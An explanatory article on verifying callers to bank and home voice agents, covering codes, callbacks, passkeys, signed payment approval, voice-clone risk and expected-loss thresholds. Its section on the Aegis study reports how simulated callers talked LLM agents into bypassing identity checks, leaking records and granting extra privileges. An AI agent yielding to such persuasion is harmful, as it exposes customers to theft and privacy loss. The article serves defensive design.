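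Temoshok and colleagues therefore classify codes sent over the phone network, by text or call, as "restricted", the only method in the guidelines with that status. An agency that uses them must explicitly accept the risk, warn users, offer at least one unrestricted alternative and plan for the possibility that NIST will stop allowing them. It should look for warning signs, such as a recent SIM change, before sending a code. The code must have at least six digits, work only once and expire within 10 minutes. Email isn't allowed for this purpose.

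A code-generating app avoids the phone network, but its codes share a more common weakness: people read them out to fraudsters. A fraudster poses as the bank on a call to a customer, and as the customer on a call to the bank's agent. The agent asks for a code, the fraudster asks the customer for it, and the customer reads it out. For this reason, the guidelines don't count any code that a person copies by hand as resistant to phishing.

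A voice agent that asks for codes also undermines the advice banks give their customers. BankID, Norway's electronic identity service, tells people in its *Advice on security* that neither it nor their bank will ever ask for codes by phone. A customer who regularly reads codes to the bank's agent will find it harder to recognise a fraudster who asks for one.

The agent can avoid this by sending the code in the opposite direction. It reads out six digits and the customer types them into the bank's app, so the customer never has to tell a caller anything secret. NIST accepts this arrangement. A fraudster on the phone with both the agent and the customer could still pass the digits along, so the app must also show what the customer is approving.

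Codes work especially poorly for an assistant that runs on the phone and can read the phone's messages. Someone who fools the assistant with a cloned voice might have it fetch the code. The guidelines allow the request and the code to arrive on the same device only if the device doesn't pass information between the two channels without the user's participation.

The **caller's number** is useful for finding an account but weak evidence of identity. The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) describes fraudsters who make a bank's number appear on a customer's screen, and the same technique can make a call to the bank seem to come from a customer. In the US, many phone companies now sign caller numbers using the STIR/SHAKEN framework. The strongest signature means the company knows its customer and has confirmed their right to use the number. This makes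 numbers harder to fake, but calls from a borrowed or stolen phone get the same signature.

**Calling back** works better because the bank chooses the number. In the Fideuram fraud, the call that seemed to confirm the request came from the fraudsters. An agent that hangs up and dials the customer's registered number reaches whoever controls that line, regardless of who made the first call. The agent should then state the request, such as "Did you ask us to send €480 to Marek Novak?", because a customer who didn't make it will probably object. If the agent only asked "Is this Anna?", a customer who knew nothing about the payment would truthfully say yes.

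A call back is the easiest of the stronger proofs for someone who is driving or cooking. Its main weakness is that a fraudster can redirect it with a SIM swap or call forwarding. The fraudster can also ask the bank to change the registered number first. NIST treats a new number as a new authenticator. Before adding one, the agency must verify the user at the highest level available on the account or the level at which the new number will be used, whichever is lower. The agency must also notify the user separately.

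### Approval on a registered device

The simplest form of app approval shows a message such as "Are you trying to log in?" and a button. Fraudsters who already have a password have beaten this by sending repeated prompts until the user presses "approve" to make them stop. Temoshok and colleagues no longer accept this kind of prompt, even if it asks the user to compare two codes, because people approve without comparing them. The user must instead copy a code from one channel to the other. Picking the code from a short list isn't enough, because the user could guess.

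A **passkey** replaces the code with a pair of cryptographic keys. The bank stores the public key, and the private key stays on the customer's device or synchronises between their devices. To log in, the customer unlocks the private key with a fingerprint, face or PIN, and the device uses the key to sign a random value from the bank. WebAuthn, the web standard behind passkeys, ties each key to the bank's verified web address, so a fake site can't obtain a signature that the real bank would accept. PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains* reports that the latest version of the standard became final in August 2026.

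A passkey shows only that somebody approved something through the bank's genuine site or app. A phone call has no web address, so the passkey can't show that this person is the one talking to the agent. The bank therefore has to make clear to the customer what they are approving.

### One payment from request to execution

Suppose a customer calls their bank's voice agent to pay a roofer. A secure version of the process has six steps:

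1. **Request.** The customer says, "Send 480 euros to Marek Novak." The language model turns this into a draft payment with a payee and an amount.
2. **Fixed details.** The bank's payment software looks up Novak's account and stores the draft as a record that the model can't change. It adds a payment number, a random value and an expiry time.
3. **Prompt.** The agent asks the customer to check their phone, and the bank sends an approval request to the registered device.
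4. **Approval screen.** The phone shows "Pay €480.00 to Marek Novak, account ending 4417". If the agent misheard the amount or chose the wrong Novak, the customer can see it here.
5. **Signature.** The customer unlocks the private key, and the phone signs the details on the screen.
6. **Execution.** The payment software checks the signature against its stored record and makes the payment once. It then reports the result to the agent, which tells the customer.

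In simplified form, the phone computes

$$\sigma = \text{Sign}_{k}\big(H(m)\big), \qquad m = (\text{payee account},\ \text{amount},\ \text{currency},\ \text{payment number},\ r,\ t)$$

Here $k$ is the private key, $r$ is the random value and $t$ is the expiry time. $H$ is a hash function, which condenses the details into a short string that changes if any of them changes. The bank makes a payment $m'$ only if

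$$\text{Verify}_{K}\big(H(m'),\ \sigma\big) = 1$$

where $K$ is the matching public key. If a manipulated model changes €480 to €4,800 after the approval, the check fails. The random value prevents anyone from using the same signature for a second payment. Someone with a perfect voice clone could complete step 1 but couldn't complete step 5 without the customer's phone.

EU law already requires this link between approval and payment for many electronic payments. Article 5 of the European Commission regulation calls it dynamic linking. The payer must see the amount and the payee, the resulting authentication code must be specific to both, and any change to either must invalidate the code. The preamble lists digital signatures as one acceptable basis for such a code (Official Journal of the European Union, 2018).

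Several technical standards cover parts of the process. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021), or CIBA, handles requests that start on one device and are approved on another, and it lists call centres among its uses. The agent's software sends the customer's identifier to an identity service, along with a short "binding message" for the customer to check. The service then asks the customer to approve the request on their phone. If they do, the agent's software receives a token that permits the action.

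The binding message is a brief text and doesn't have to include the payment details. A companion standard, Rich Authorization Requests, can carry details in structured fields. Idura's *Caller authentication* documents a service that combines the two. The service displays the binding message in the Swedish BankID app and uses a structured field to record who placed the call.

*Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026), which the web standards body W3C is developing, extends WebAuthn to payments. The browser itself shows the customer the payee and amount in a way that a malicious website can't bypass, and includes them in the signed data. With an ordinary passkey, a bank could put payment details into the random value that the passkey signs, but nothing would guarantee that the customer saw them. The extension can also add a key that never leaves one device, because a passkey that synchronises across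 devices doesn't prove possession of a particular phone.

The extension is still a draft, and it is designed for online checkouts, so a voice agent would have to open a web page on the customer's phone. According to Web Platform DX's *Secure payment confirmation*, Chrome and Edge support it, but Safari and Firefox do not. For now, most banks would probably do better to build the same steps into their own apps.

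Sweden's BankID, which is separate from Norway's, already offers something similar for phone calls. Through */phone/sign*, a company provides the customer's identity number, a text for the app to display, and who placed the call. The customer reads and signs the text, and the company can require a PIN even if the customer normally uses a fingerprint.

Approval doesn't have to slow the call down much. *Safe conversation*, a page from the Norwegian company BankID, says that ordinary identification by phone takes 60 to 90 seconds, while identification through BankID's portal takes 20. Customers can also identify themselves while they wait in the queue. These are the company's own figures, and they cover only identification, not the time a customer would need to read the details of a payment.

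A customer who is driving can't safely read an approval screen. The agent could prepare the payment and hold it until the customer has stopped. In CIBA's published example, the request expires after two minutes, but the agent's software can request a longer limit. The agent could also wait to send the prompt until the customer says they are ready.

When an assistant runs on the customer's phone, the request and the approval happen on the same device, so somebody who picks up the unlocked phone could make the request and approve it. NIST requires the user to present the PIN or fingerprint again for the approval, separately from unlocking the phone. An assistant that can operate the phone's screen should also be unable to press the approval button.

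### When the real customer approves the fraud

A signature shows that the customer's device approved a payment, but the customer may have been deceived. The fraudster on two calls can still ask the bank's agent for a transfer, then tell the customer to expect a message about a "refund". If the screen says only "Confirm your identity", the customer has little reason to refuse. A screen that says "Pay €480.00 to Marek Novak" at least contradicts the refund story.

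According to Assently's *Security check when using the direct identification flow in Swedish BankID*, the Swedish BankID app has asked customers since November 2023 to confirm that they placed the call, and it warns of fraud if they don't. A customer who got a call from a fraudster posing as the bank should notice that the question doesn't fit, but the fraudster is still on the line and can tell them to answer yes.

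CIBA includes an optional code to guard against unwanted prompts. The customer must give the code before anyone can send a prompt to their phone. Fernandez and colleagues suggest that call centres can do without the code when they identify customers by caller number, but that seems unwise where fraudsters can fake the number.

In the EU, these differences also determine who bears the loss. If a fraudster makes a payment with stolen login details, the customer didn't authorise it. *Payment services* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026) describes an October ruling that the bank must refund the customer promptly, even if it believes the customer was grossly negligent. The bank can try to recover the money afterwards, but it has to prove the negligence. A payment that the customer was tricked into approving generally counts as authorised, so this protection doesn't apply.

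New EU payment rules would change that for one kind of fraud. According to The Portugal Brief, banks would have to refund consumers deceived by someone posing as their own bank, unless they had good reason to suspect fraud or gross negligence by the customer. The rules would also impose a default four-hour delay before a higher payment limit takes effect, so a fraudster couldn't get a customer to raise the limit and empty the account in one call. The European Parliament is due to hold its final vote on 14 December 2026, and most of the rules would apply 21 months after entering into force.

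### What happens when callers try to persuade the agent

A fraudster may also try to persuade the agent to skip the check. *Aegis* (Li, Chen and Wei, 2026) tested this with seven models from OpenAI, Google and the Qwen family, acting as agents for a bank, an IT help desk and a logistics company. The agents identified callers by a phone number or email address plus a security answer or account number. An automated caller based on GPT-4o had up to ten turns for each attack, posing as an impatient customer, a confused elderly person or one of three other characters. A language model then judged from the transcript whether the attack had succeeded.

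The researchers ran the attacks twice. In one version, the agent could read customer records directly. In the other, it could only submit queries to the database and receive results. These are the ranges across the seven models:

| Attack | Agent can read records | Agent can only submit queries |
|---|---|---|
| Getting past the identity check | 9.2–18.0% | 0% |
| Extracting private data | 13.6–27.8% | 0% |
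| Gaining privileges the caller shouldn't have | 6.4–27.8% | 3.2–14.8% |
| Planting false data or instructions | 3.6–18.8% | 7.2–15.2% |

(The paper's text gives 20.8% as the highest rate for getting past the identity check, but its results table gives 18.0%.)

A model that can read the account record can see the correct security answer and the balance. A persuasive caller might get it to give a hint, accept an answer that is nearly right, or read out the balance before finishing the check. With query-only access, the model passes the caller's answer to a separate function, which compares it with the stored one. If they match, the function returns a session token, which the account tools require. A caller who doesn't know the answer can't get the balance even by convincing the model, because the model can't see the stored answer or create a token.

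The attackers in those runs never got past the identity check, but they had no stolen credentials, and the agents had instructions to end the call after two failed attempts. A fraudster who already knows the customer's city of birth would pass at once, so the result doesn't show that security questions are safe.

For the other attacks, including those on private data, the bank caller's instructions included valid credentials. The privilege results therefore describe callers who could pass the identity check and then asked for too much, such as a higher credit limit. Query-only access reduced these successes but didn't stop them, because little besides the model prevented them. The bank's tool for raising credit limits could approve requests automatically in the test. At the IT desk, the rule that only IT staff could run system commands was a sentence in the model's prompt. The prompts also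 told the agents never to refuse to help, which may have made them easier to persuade.

Against every model, people got past identity checks three to five percentage points more often than the automated caller, succeeding 13.6% to 22.0% of the time. Li and colleagues attribute this to people's ability to improvise.

The tests included no voice matching, so they don't show whether adding it would have helped. None of the models is newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and current ones may be harder to persuade. The paper describes 50 attempts per model for each kind of attack, but a rate such as 9.2% can't come from 50 attempts, so the exact sample size is unclear. The zeros should hold for newer models better than the other figures, because they depend mostly on how the software restricts the model.

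### Keeping secrets and permissions outside the model

These results suggest giving the language model as little to protect as possible. A separate verification service should hold the secrets, compare the caller's answer and return only whether the check passed. The service should also count failed attempts, because a caller might manipulate the model into not counting them. The European Commission regulation allows at most five consecutive failures before a block. It also forbids revealing which element was wrong, so the agent shouldn't tell a caller that the PIN was right but the code was wrong.

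The software around the model should record the result and attach it to the call. In Aegis, the token passed through the model, which had to supply it to each tool. Keeping the token away from the model is safer, because the model then can't leak it or use it for a different customer.

Every tool should also check permissions itself. A function that raises credit limits can look up the bank's policy and the customer's current limit, then refuse any increase the policy doesn't allow. The model can still explain the refusal, but a caller who persuades the model still won't get the increase.

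In a cascade, the software can remove a spoken PIN from the transcript before it reaches the language model, the logs or the agent's memory. A model that takes audio directly will receive the PIN unless the software diverts the audio first. The software can hand the call to a separate recogniser while the customer speaks the PIN, or the customer can enter it on the keypad.

The payment software should also write the text on the approval screen, using the same record that it will later execute. If the model writes the text, an attacker could manipulate it into showing €48 when the record contains €4,800, and the customer would sign a false description. The Swedish BankID service can't detect the mismatch, because it accepts whatever text the bank sends, along with optional data that the app doesn't display.

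## Matching the proof required to the stakes of the action

An operator can decide when a voice agent should ask for more proof by comparing the loss it expects from impostors with the burden of asking. Requiring phone approval for every request would make the agent too tedious for tasks like setting a timer, while accepting a voice match for everything would let anyone with a good clone of the user's voice empty an account.

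### The expected-loss rule

Let $p$ be the probability that a request comes from an impostor, given everything the agent has checked so far. Let $L$ be the loss if the agent carries out an impostor's request, and $c$ the cost of one more check, including the customer's time. Acting at once costs $pL$ on average. Checking first costs $c$, assuming for now that the check stops every impostor. The agent should act without a further check only if

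$$pL < c, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad L < \frac{c}{p}$$

The figures in this example are assumptions, not measurements:

- One request in 1,000 comes from an impostor, and half of the impostors use a voice clone.
- The voice match accepts 98% of owners, 1% of ordinary impostors and 80% of clones.
- A further check costs the equivalent of €0.50.

The figure for clones is close to the highest rate Hong and colleagues measured. The €0.50 is the value of two minutes at €15 an hour. In a survey by Digidentity, which sells identity checks, 62% of people said they would tolerate at most two minutes of extra checking, according to SC Media UK's *British banking customers express concerns over AI deepfake security*.

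In a million requests, the voice match would then give these results:

| Who is speaking | Requests | Accepted by the voice match |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | 999,000 | 979,020 |
| Ordinary impostors | 500 | 5 |
| Impostors using clones | 500 | 400 |

After a match, the probability of an impostor is

$$p = \frac{5 + 400}{979{,}020 + 5 + 400} \approx 0.041\%$$

and the limit is $0.50 / 0.00041$, or about €1,200. Transfers above that need a further check.

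Clones account for 400 of the 405 impostors who get through, or 99% of the remaining risk. Reducing the acceptance of ordinary impostors tenfold, to 0.1%, would raise the limit by only about €14. The share of impostors who use clones matters far more:

| Impostors who use clones | Impostors accepted per million requests | Limit without a further check |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | €49,000 |
| 1% | 18 | €27,300 |
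| 10% | 89 | €5,500 |
| 50% | 405 | €1,200 |
| All | 800 | €610 |

Without a voice match, $p$ would be 0.1% and the limit €500. A match raises the limit by a factor of about 2.4 if half of the impostors use clones, and almost a hundredfold if none do.

A failed match is more informative than a successful one. The voice match rejects 19,980 owners and 595 impostors, so a rejected speaker has a 2.9% chance of being an impostor. Any request that puts more than about €17 at risk then needs another check.

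### Choosing between checks

Real checks differ in cost and in how many impostors they stop. If a check stops a share $q$ of the impostors who passed the voice match, the total expected cost is $c + (1-q)pL$, and the operator should pick the option with the lowest total. Suppose that a PIN costs €0.20 and stops 70% of those impostors, while phone approval costs €0.50 and stops 98%:

| Transfer | No further check | PIN | Phone approval |
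|---|---|---|---|
| €300 | **€0.12** | €0.24 | €0.50 |
| €1,000 | €0.41 | **€0.32** | €0.51 |
| €5,000 | €2.07 | €0.82 | **€0.54** |

With these figures, the agent should ask for no proof for transfers up to about €690, a PIN for those between about €690 and €2,590, and phone approval above that. Quicker checks would change these limits. If phone approval took 20 seconds instead of two minutes, it would cost about €0.08 and be worth requesting for almost any transfer above €200.

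The cost of a check should also include the cost of handling genuine customers who fail it. If one genuine customer in 50 fails and then needs a €10 call with staff, the average cost rises by €0.20.

Three simplifications make the €1,200 limit too generous. The first is the assumption that impostors make up the same share of requests, whatever the type or amount. Fraudsters rarely call to pay somebody's electricity bill, so they make up a larger share of requests to pay a new account. If that share is one in 100, the limit falls to about €120. Fraudsters who discover the limit will also ask for slightly less than it, which raises the share of impostors among requests the agent no longer checks.

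The rule also treats each transfer separately, although an impostor who gets €1,100 can ask for another €1,100. And it relies on averages, which suit a bank with millions of customers better than a household that could lose all its savings in one call, so the household has reason to set a lower limit. An operator that doesn't have to refund victims has reason to set a higher one, because it pays for the checks but not for the thefts.

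### What different actions require

Many harms have no obvious price. An operator can still apply the rule by asking what sum of money would be about as bad. If having a medical record read out to a stranger is worse than losing €1,200, it needs at least as much proof as a €1,200 transfer. The table gives reasonable starting points for a home or personal assistant and for a bank's agent:

| Action | Possible loss | Can the owner undo it? | Privacy or physical danger | Proof needed |
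|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set a timer or play music | Almost none | Yes | None | None |
| Lock a door | Small | Yes | Slight, as it could lock somebody out | None |
| Order household goods | Up to the spending cap | Usually, by returning them | Low | Voice match |
| Read out a calendar | Indirect | No | Moderate, as it shows when the home is empty | Voice match |
| Read out bank or health records | Indirect but possibly large | No | High | Phone approval |
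| Send a message in the owner's name | Depends on who believes it | Rarely | Moderate | Voice match, or phone approval if it asks for money |
| Pay an existing payee | The amount | Sometimes | Low | Voice match up to the limit, then phone approval |
| Pay a new payee | The amount | Rarely | Low | Phone approval, plus a delay or second approver for large sums |
| Unlock a door or disarm an alarm | Burglary | No | High | PIN or phone approval |
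| Turn on an oven | Fire | No | High | Confirmation from somebody who can see the oven |
| Change a phone number, password or voiceprint | Whatever the account can later release | Only if the owner notices | High | Approval on the existing device, notice to the old contact details and a delay |

The oven is included because proof of identity doesn't remove every danger. The real owner can still start a fire by turning it on with a chopping board inside.

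An action can be reversed in practice only if somebody notices it went wrong. In their survey of voice agents, Xu and colleagues use the term "agency closure" for the steps after an action, in which the system observes the result, compares it with what the user intended, repairs any mismatch and reports back. If an impostor gave the order, a report over the same audio channel reaches only the impostor, so the report has to reach the owner through a second channel, such as a notification on a registered phone.

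**Changes to contact details and voiceprints** can enable later thefts, even though the changes themselves move no money. If a new phone number gives a fraudster a 50% chance of later taking €20,000, the expected loss from the change is €10,000, more than eight times the transfer limit.

Companies are making phone numbers and email addresses more valuable to fraudsters by sending more codes to them. According to a notice from the financial company National Life, clients of one of Fidelity's investment portals can no longer skip verification on a trusted device from August 20, 2026. They have to respond to a request sent to the email address or phone number on file every time they log in.

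Companies can also create a loop by accident. P1FCU, a US credit union, sends a one-time code to the member's stored email address or phone number before it registers a voiceprint. This is sensible, but if a company with this policy also let callers change their phone number after a voice match, a fraudster could use a cloned voice to change the number, then use the new number to register their own voice. If one proof can be used to replace another, the second should therefore not be enough on its own to set up or replace the first.

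Another credit union, PACU, enrols members automatically when they call certain teams, unless they opt out. This is safe only if the caller has already passed a different check.

### Caps, delays and second approvers

A **spending cap** limits the total an impostor can take through repeated requests. If an operator is willing to risk at most €1,200 on a voice match, that limit should apply to all transfers made before the owner is likely to notice, not to each transfer. If the owner checks the account once a week, that is about €170 a day. An immediate notification shortens the time to discovery, which allows a higher daily cap. A single cap needs to cover all channels combined, because otherwise a fraudster who reaches the cap by phone could continue on the customer's smart speaker.

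**Delays** give the owner time to cancel. Suppose the bank notifies a customer's registered phone and holds the transfer for a day, and 70% of victims cancel in time. The expected loss then falls by 70%, so the limit in the example rises from about €1,200 to €4,000. The fraudster must not be able to shorten the delay with the same voice match, or change the number that receives the notification.

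Recovering money after it has left is much less certain. Reuters reported that most of the transfers in the Fideuram case went to accounts in China and Hong Kong. The money still missing passed through a network of foreign accounts and ended up in cryptocurrency. But a delay inconveniences honest customers, such as somebody who needs to pay a tow-truck driver now, so it makes most sense for large payments to new payees.

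A **second approver** helps if that person checks the request independently. If a fraudster can deceive each of two approvers 10% of the time, and the second doesn't rely on the first, the fraudster deceives both 1% of the time. But if the second carries out whatever the first has approved, as Fideuram's finance department did, the risk stays at 10%.

Citi's *AI Deepfake*, a guide for the bank's clients, advises companies not to give anyone sole authority over payments. It also advises them to verify requests through an independent channel and to keep their normal controls, including approval of new payees, even when a payment is urgent. Fraudsters use pressure and secrecy to get exceptions. A voice agent can be harder to rush than an employee if the payment software enforces these controls and the language model can't waive them, as the Aegis experiments suggest.

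**Limited session permissions** reduce the harm one mistaken decision can cause. According to Ye and colleagues, Homebot by default lets its language model run up to 200 rounds of tool use on one request, so a single misattributed request could trigger a long series of actions. The software could instead start each session with harmless tools, add ordering and calendar tools after a voice match, and provide a payment tool only for one approved payment. The permission should end with that payment, because someone else may be holding the phone a minute later.

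Customers can also block an action in advance. US investors' holdings can move between brokerages through a system called ACATS, and some firms let investors block these transfers. In an August 2026 letter published by the Senate Finance Committee, US senators praised Fidelity and Vanguard for letting customers manage the block themselves. J.P. Morgan, Robinhood, Webull and Wells Fargo told the senators' offices that only customer service could turn the block on or off, though Robinhood and Webull agreed to change this. If customer service will lift a block after a phone call and the firm identifies callers by voice, the block adds very little protection against voice clones.

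### What home and phone assistants allow

Apple, Google and Amazon let people do a fair amount with only a recognised voice, and mostly reserve PINs and phone approval for purchases, locks and some personal requests.

On Apple's HomePod speaker, a recognised voice gives a household member access to their music, the Find My location service and secure accessories such as locks. According to Apple's *Set up voice recognition on HomePod or HomePod mini*, a further setting, Personal Requests, lets that person send and read messages, make calls, check the calendar and run shortcuts on their iPhone. HomePod may first send some requests to the iPhone for authentication.

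Apple protects enrolment better than everyday use. In *Set up voice recognition and Personal Requests*, Apple tells each member to turn on two-factor authentication before enrolling a voice. After fulfilling a Personal Request, Apple sends a notification to the owner's phone or tablet, unless the owner has turned this off. The notification can reveal an intrusion, but it comes too late to stop an impostor from hearing a message. When Siri can't tell who is speaking, it may ask for the speaker's name. The agent should use that name only to choose which voiceprint to compare with the speaker's voice.

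Google presents Voice Match mainly as a way to personalise music, calendars and commuting updates. In an older version of its help page, Google warns that someone with a similar voice might be able to access the owner's personal results, including sending an email or viewing the calendar. If nobody has enrolled a voice and the person who set up the device allows personal results, anybody in the room can get them. By the standards of the table above, a voice match is reasonable proof for viewing the calendar but weak proof for sending email, because a convincing message from the owner's account could deceive other people.

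Amazon gives developers of Alexa apps, which it calls skills, a numerical confidence level for the speaker's identity. According to Amazon's *Add PIN Confirmation to Alexa Skills*, updated in July 2026, the highest level, 400, requires both voice recognition and a PIN. Entering too many wrong PINs locks the PIN method.

The developer decides whether the PIN is mandatory or optional. The skill has to check the result, since Alexa may return a lower level than the skill requested. If the PIN is optional and the user hasn't turned it on, Amazon's sample code completes the request anyway, so a developer who copies that code for a money transfer would be relying on the voice alone.

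In Amazon's own example, the user must give a PIN before booking a five-dollar ride. At the impostor rate assumed above, the expected loss is about a fifth of a cent, which is far less than the value of the few seconds it takes to say the PIN. But a spoken code can also prevent accidental orders, according to Amazon's *Require a Voice Code for Purchases with Alexa*, which describes an optional four-digit code for purchases.

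Smart locks follow the expected-loss rule more closely. LOQED, a lock maker, requires a PIN to open a door through Google's assistant but not to lock it. eufy's *How to unlock the Smart Lock R20* describes a similar PIN for unlocking with Alexa. Nuki, another lock maker, says Google Home currently can't lock or unlock its doors by voice. Nuki blames Google's switch to Gemini and a limitation in how the new assistant handles actions that need a PIN. Losing voice unlocking is the safe way for such a feature to fail, but there was little reason for customers to lose voice locking too.

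### What banks do with voice recognition

Many banks still accept a voice match as a caller's main proof of identity. Lloyds Bank's *Voice ID* tells customers to enter their details and say "My voice is my password". Lloyds assures them that nobody else can use Voice ID on their behalf because each voice is unique, but in 2023 the reporter Joseph Cox passed this check with a clone of his own voice. The bank also advises people who use a speech synthesiser against Voice ID, since some synthesisers share the same voice. Lloyds thus concedes that a machine can produce a matching voice, which is hard to reconcile with its assurance.

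If the match fails, Lloyds can instead ask security questions, or ask for a security number or password if the customer has one. An attacker can use this fallback too, so the voice check adds little protection if the questions are easy to answer.

In *DRN-5929733*, a decision from early 2026, the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service considered a complaint from a customer who failed the voice check at first direct, part of HSBC. He said that the system struggled with regional accents and that the bank had denied him an alternative. The ombudsman rejected the complaint. She saw no evidence of a problem with accents, noted that reception on the call was poor, and found that staff had offered to ask him questions and to transfer him to a colleague. She also wrote that Voice ID "cannot be guessed or imitated like a password or PIN". The evidence on cloning contradicts this, but her conclusion that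 the bank had treated him fairly doesn't depend on that claim, because the case didn't involve an impostor.

In the US, PLANADVISER lists TIAA, Transamerica, Fidelity, Schwab and Empower among the retirement and investment firms that use voice tools to verify identity. TIAA customers can identify themselves with a voiceprint when they call to transfer funds or check a balance. Charles Schwab's *Schwab voice ID Service* (2014) promised an end to PINs and personal questions, but added in the small print that higher-risk transactions might still need a PIN. Keeping the PIN for those transactions is a better policy than dropping it entirely.

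Other banks are keeping the technology too. Identity Week's *NatWest to change biometric data rules for online banking users* reports that from May 20, 2026, NatWest would change its legal basis for biometric checks from customers' consent to "legitimate interests". The checks would work as before.

Amazon set May 20, 2026 as the end of support for Voice ID, the voice-matching feature in its call-centre product, and recommended a competitor, Pindrop, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop*. Simon Marchand, a fraud and biometrics consultant, blamed too little investment and expertise at Amazon, so the decision doesn't show that voice matching had become unworkable.

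Microsoft scheduled voice authentication in its call-centre product for September 15, 2026. *Dynamics 365 Contact Center* describes one-time passwords and knowledge questions as optional additions. A company that leaves them out could let callers make transactions on a voice match alone.

### What payment law requires

EU law starts from a stricter default than the expected-loss rule. The European Commission's 2018 regulation exempts only certain low-risk payments from its two-element check. A bank may skip the full check for remote payments of up to €30 each, until they exceed a cap of either €100 in total or five payments, depending on which limit the bank uses. It may also skip the check for payments to anyone on the customer's trusted list, but adding a payee to that list requires the full check, since it makes later payments easier.

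The regulation also exempts larger payments that appear low-risk if the bank's overall fraud rate is low enough. To exempt bank transfers of up to €100, a bank must keep fraud to at most 0.015% of the total value of its transfers. For transfers of up to €500, the limit is 0.005%. In the example above, impostors made 0.041% of the accepted requests. If they also took that share of the money, and the bank's other transfers were no safer, the bank wouldn't qualify for any of these exemptions. A European bank therefore couldn't normally rely on a €1,200 voice-only limit, even if its own losses justified one.

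It is less clear how this applies to a telephone agent. The preamble to the underlying EU directive says that telephone orders don't need the same protection as payments made through electronic devices. Its drafters were probably thinking of customers talking to staff, and an automated agent that takes the order and makes the payment looks much more like an electronic device.

Seers reports in *Britain's banks see fraud cases spike after refund rules take effect* that British losses from authorised push payment fraud, in which customers are tricked into making payments themselves, rose 19% in a year to £576.4 million. The increase coincided with a review of the refund rules, which affect $L$ for the bank. The more the bank has to refund, the more reason it has to delay a suspicious payment that the real customer has approved.

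### Should a voice match count as proof at all?

Supporters compare voice matching with the weak checks it replaced, mainly security questions. Behr's *HSBC Voice ID System Cuts Telephone Banking Fraud in Half*, published during the Covid-19 pandemic, reported that HSBC credited its system with halving telephone banking fraud in a year, a reduction the bank put at £249 million, and with identifying more than 43,000 fraudulent calls. This is the strongest evidence for voice matching because it comes from real attacks on a bank.

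The figure also comes from HSBC itself, has no comparison group, and predates cheap, convincing voice clones. The system may well have worked as the bank said. In the example above, a voice match stops 99% of ordinary impostors, and if nobody used clones, that would be enough to justify transfers of nearly €49,000.

The ITU's March 2026 standard presents speaker recognition as one way to reduce the risk of spoofing, and pairs it with countermeasures for each stage of the process. On that view, the problem is relying on a voice match without other safeguards, not using voice at all.

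The opposing argument is that voices are public and easy to copy, so a voice match can't rule out an impostor who has prepared. NIST's ban on voice comparison in federal systems fits this view. Sceptics can also point out that any measured rate at which systems accept cloned voices will go out of date, because cloning software keeps improving.

Both sides include companies with a commercial interest. Voice checks save banks time on every call, up to a minute according to two credit unions, PACU and Truity Credit Union. Both also tell members, in identical words, that a voiceprint is "virtually impossible to fake or duplicate", which suggests that they copied the claim from a common supplier. Fidelity calls its voice check "a very strong level of security". Microsoft advertises voice authentication as a way to reduce fraud and call-centre costs.

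Companies that sell alternatives benefit from alarm about voice cloning. ITWeb's *The next voice that robs your bank* (2026) is a press release from Untapped AI, a South African company that has applied for two US patents on technology to detect a cloned or altered voice and end the call. The company argues that nobody can trust a voice on the phone any more, and cites R2.4 billion in South African losses to digital banking crime in 2025. That total isn't limited to cloning, so it is weak evidence about cloning. A product that hung up on every suspected clone would also cut off many genuine customers, as the example of a million calls showed. In the Digidentity survey, 69% of people doubted their bank's defences against deepfakes, but their doubts don't measure how well those defences work.

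NIST's objection carries more weight than Untapped AI's because NIST has no product to sell. Still, its rule is stricter than a home speaker needs. The disagreement matters mainly for banks, where resolving it depends on how many attackers use cloned voices, and public data on that is lacking.

Without those figures, a bank should assume that anyone attempting a large theft has a clone of the customer's voice. The bank can still use a voice match to find the customer's record and screen out casual impostors, and it can treat a failed match as a warning. But a match alone shouldn't be enough to release a large payment or change a phone number.

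Banks should also stop telling customers that nobody can copy their voice. If a cloned voice authorises a payment, the customer will have to persuade the bank, and perhaps an ombudsman, that somebody else was speaking. That is much harder if the bank and the ombudsman believe a voice can't be copied.

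## What the agent should do while it is unsure

An agent will often finish its checks and still not know who is speaking. The voice match may be marginal, or the owner's phone may not respond. Refusing every doubtful request would turn away many owners, but obeying every one would let in anyone with a decent clone of the owner's voice. The agent can combine several responses that fall between these two.

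### Between obeying and refusing

| Response | When it fits best | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Do the harmless part | The request mixes safe and risky steps | A "harmless" answer may reveal something private |
| Ask a question | The words or the meaning are unclear | An impostor may give the same answer as the owner |
| Request a step-up check | The action is risky and the owner can respond now | The owner may not have the device at hand |
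| Prepare the action but hold it | The owner can't complete a check yet, and waiting costs little | Somebody has to approve or cancel it later |
| Notify the principal through a second channel | The owner can still cancel or reverse the action | An attacker may control that channel |
| Pass the call to a trained person | The usual checks have failed or don't suit the caller | Clones and good stories deceive people too |

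Suppose somebody asks a home assistant for tomorrow's weather in Lisbon and a hotel room there, charged to the saved card. The agent can give the forecast immediately and draft the booking while it waits for the owner's approval. But it should be careful about what it treats as harmless. If a visitor asks to move a dentist's appointment to three o'clock and the agent replies that three o'clock is taken, it has revealed part of the owner's calendar.

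Holding a prepared action also protects against misunderstandings. Xu and colleagues distinguish detecting that the speaker has stopped from deciding that there is enough evidence to act. A fast voice system can easily merge the two, and may then act on "send Marek 500 euros" just before the speaker adds "sorry, 50". Holding the transfer as a draft gives the speaker time to correct it as well as approve it.

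Staff who take over a call need proof beyond the caller's voice, such as an identity document shown in a branch, because listeners in the study by Barrington and colleagues usually mistook a clone for the real person. The payment software should apply the same limits to staff as to the agent. The agent should also tell staff what the caller has and hasn't proved.

### An urgent payment to somebody new

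In the bank example from the previous section, one request in 1,000 came from an impostor. Fraudsters favour urgent payments to new payees, so assume that one such request in 20 comes from an impostor, and keep the other assumptions. Out of 10,000 of these requests, the voice match accepts 9,310 from owners, 200 from clones and two or three from ordinary impostors:

$$p = \frac{200 + 2.5}{9{,}310 + 200 + 2.5} \approx 2.1\%$$

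At that rate, a €100 transfer carries an expected loss of €2.13, about four times the €0.50 cost of a check. The limit for acting on a voice match alone falls from about €1,200 to about €23. With the earlier costs, a PIN is now the cheapest option only for transfers between about €13 and €50, and phone approval is cheapest above that.

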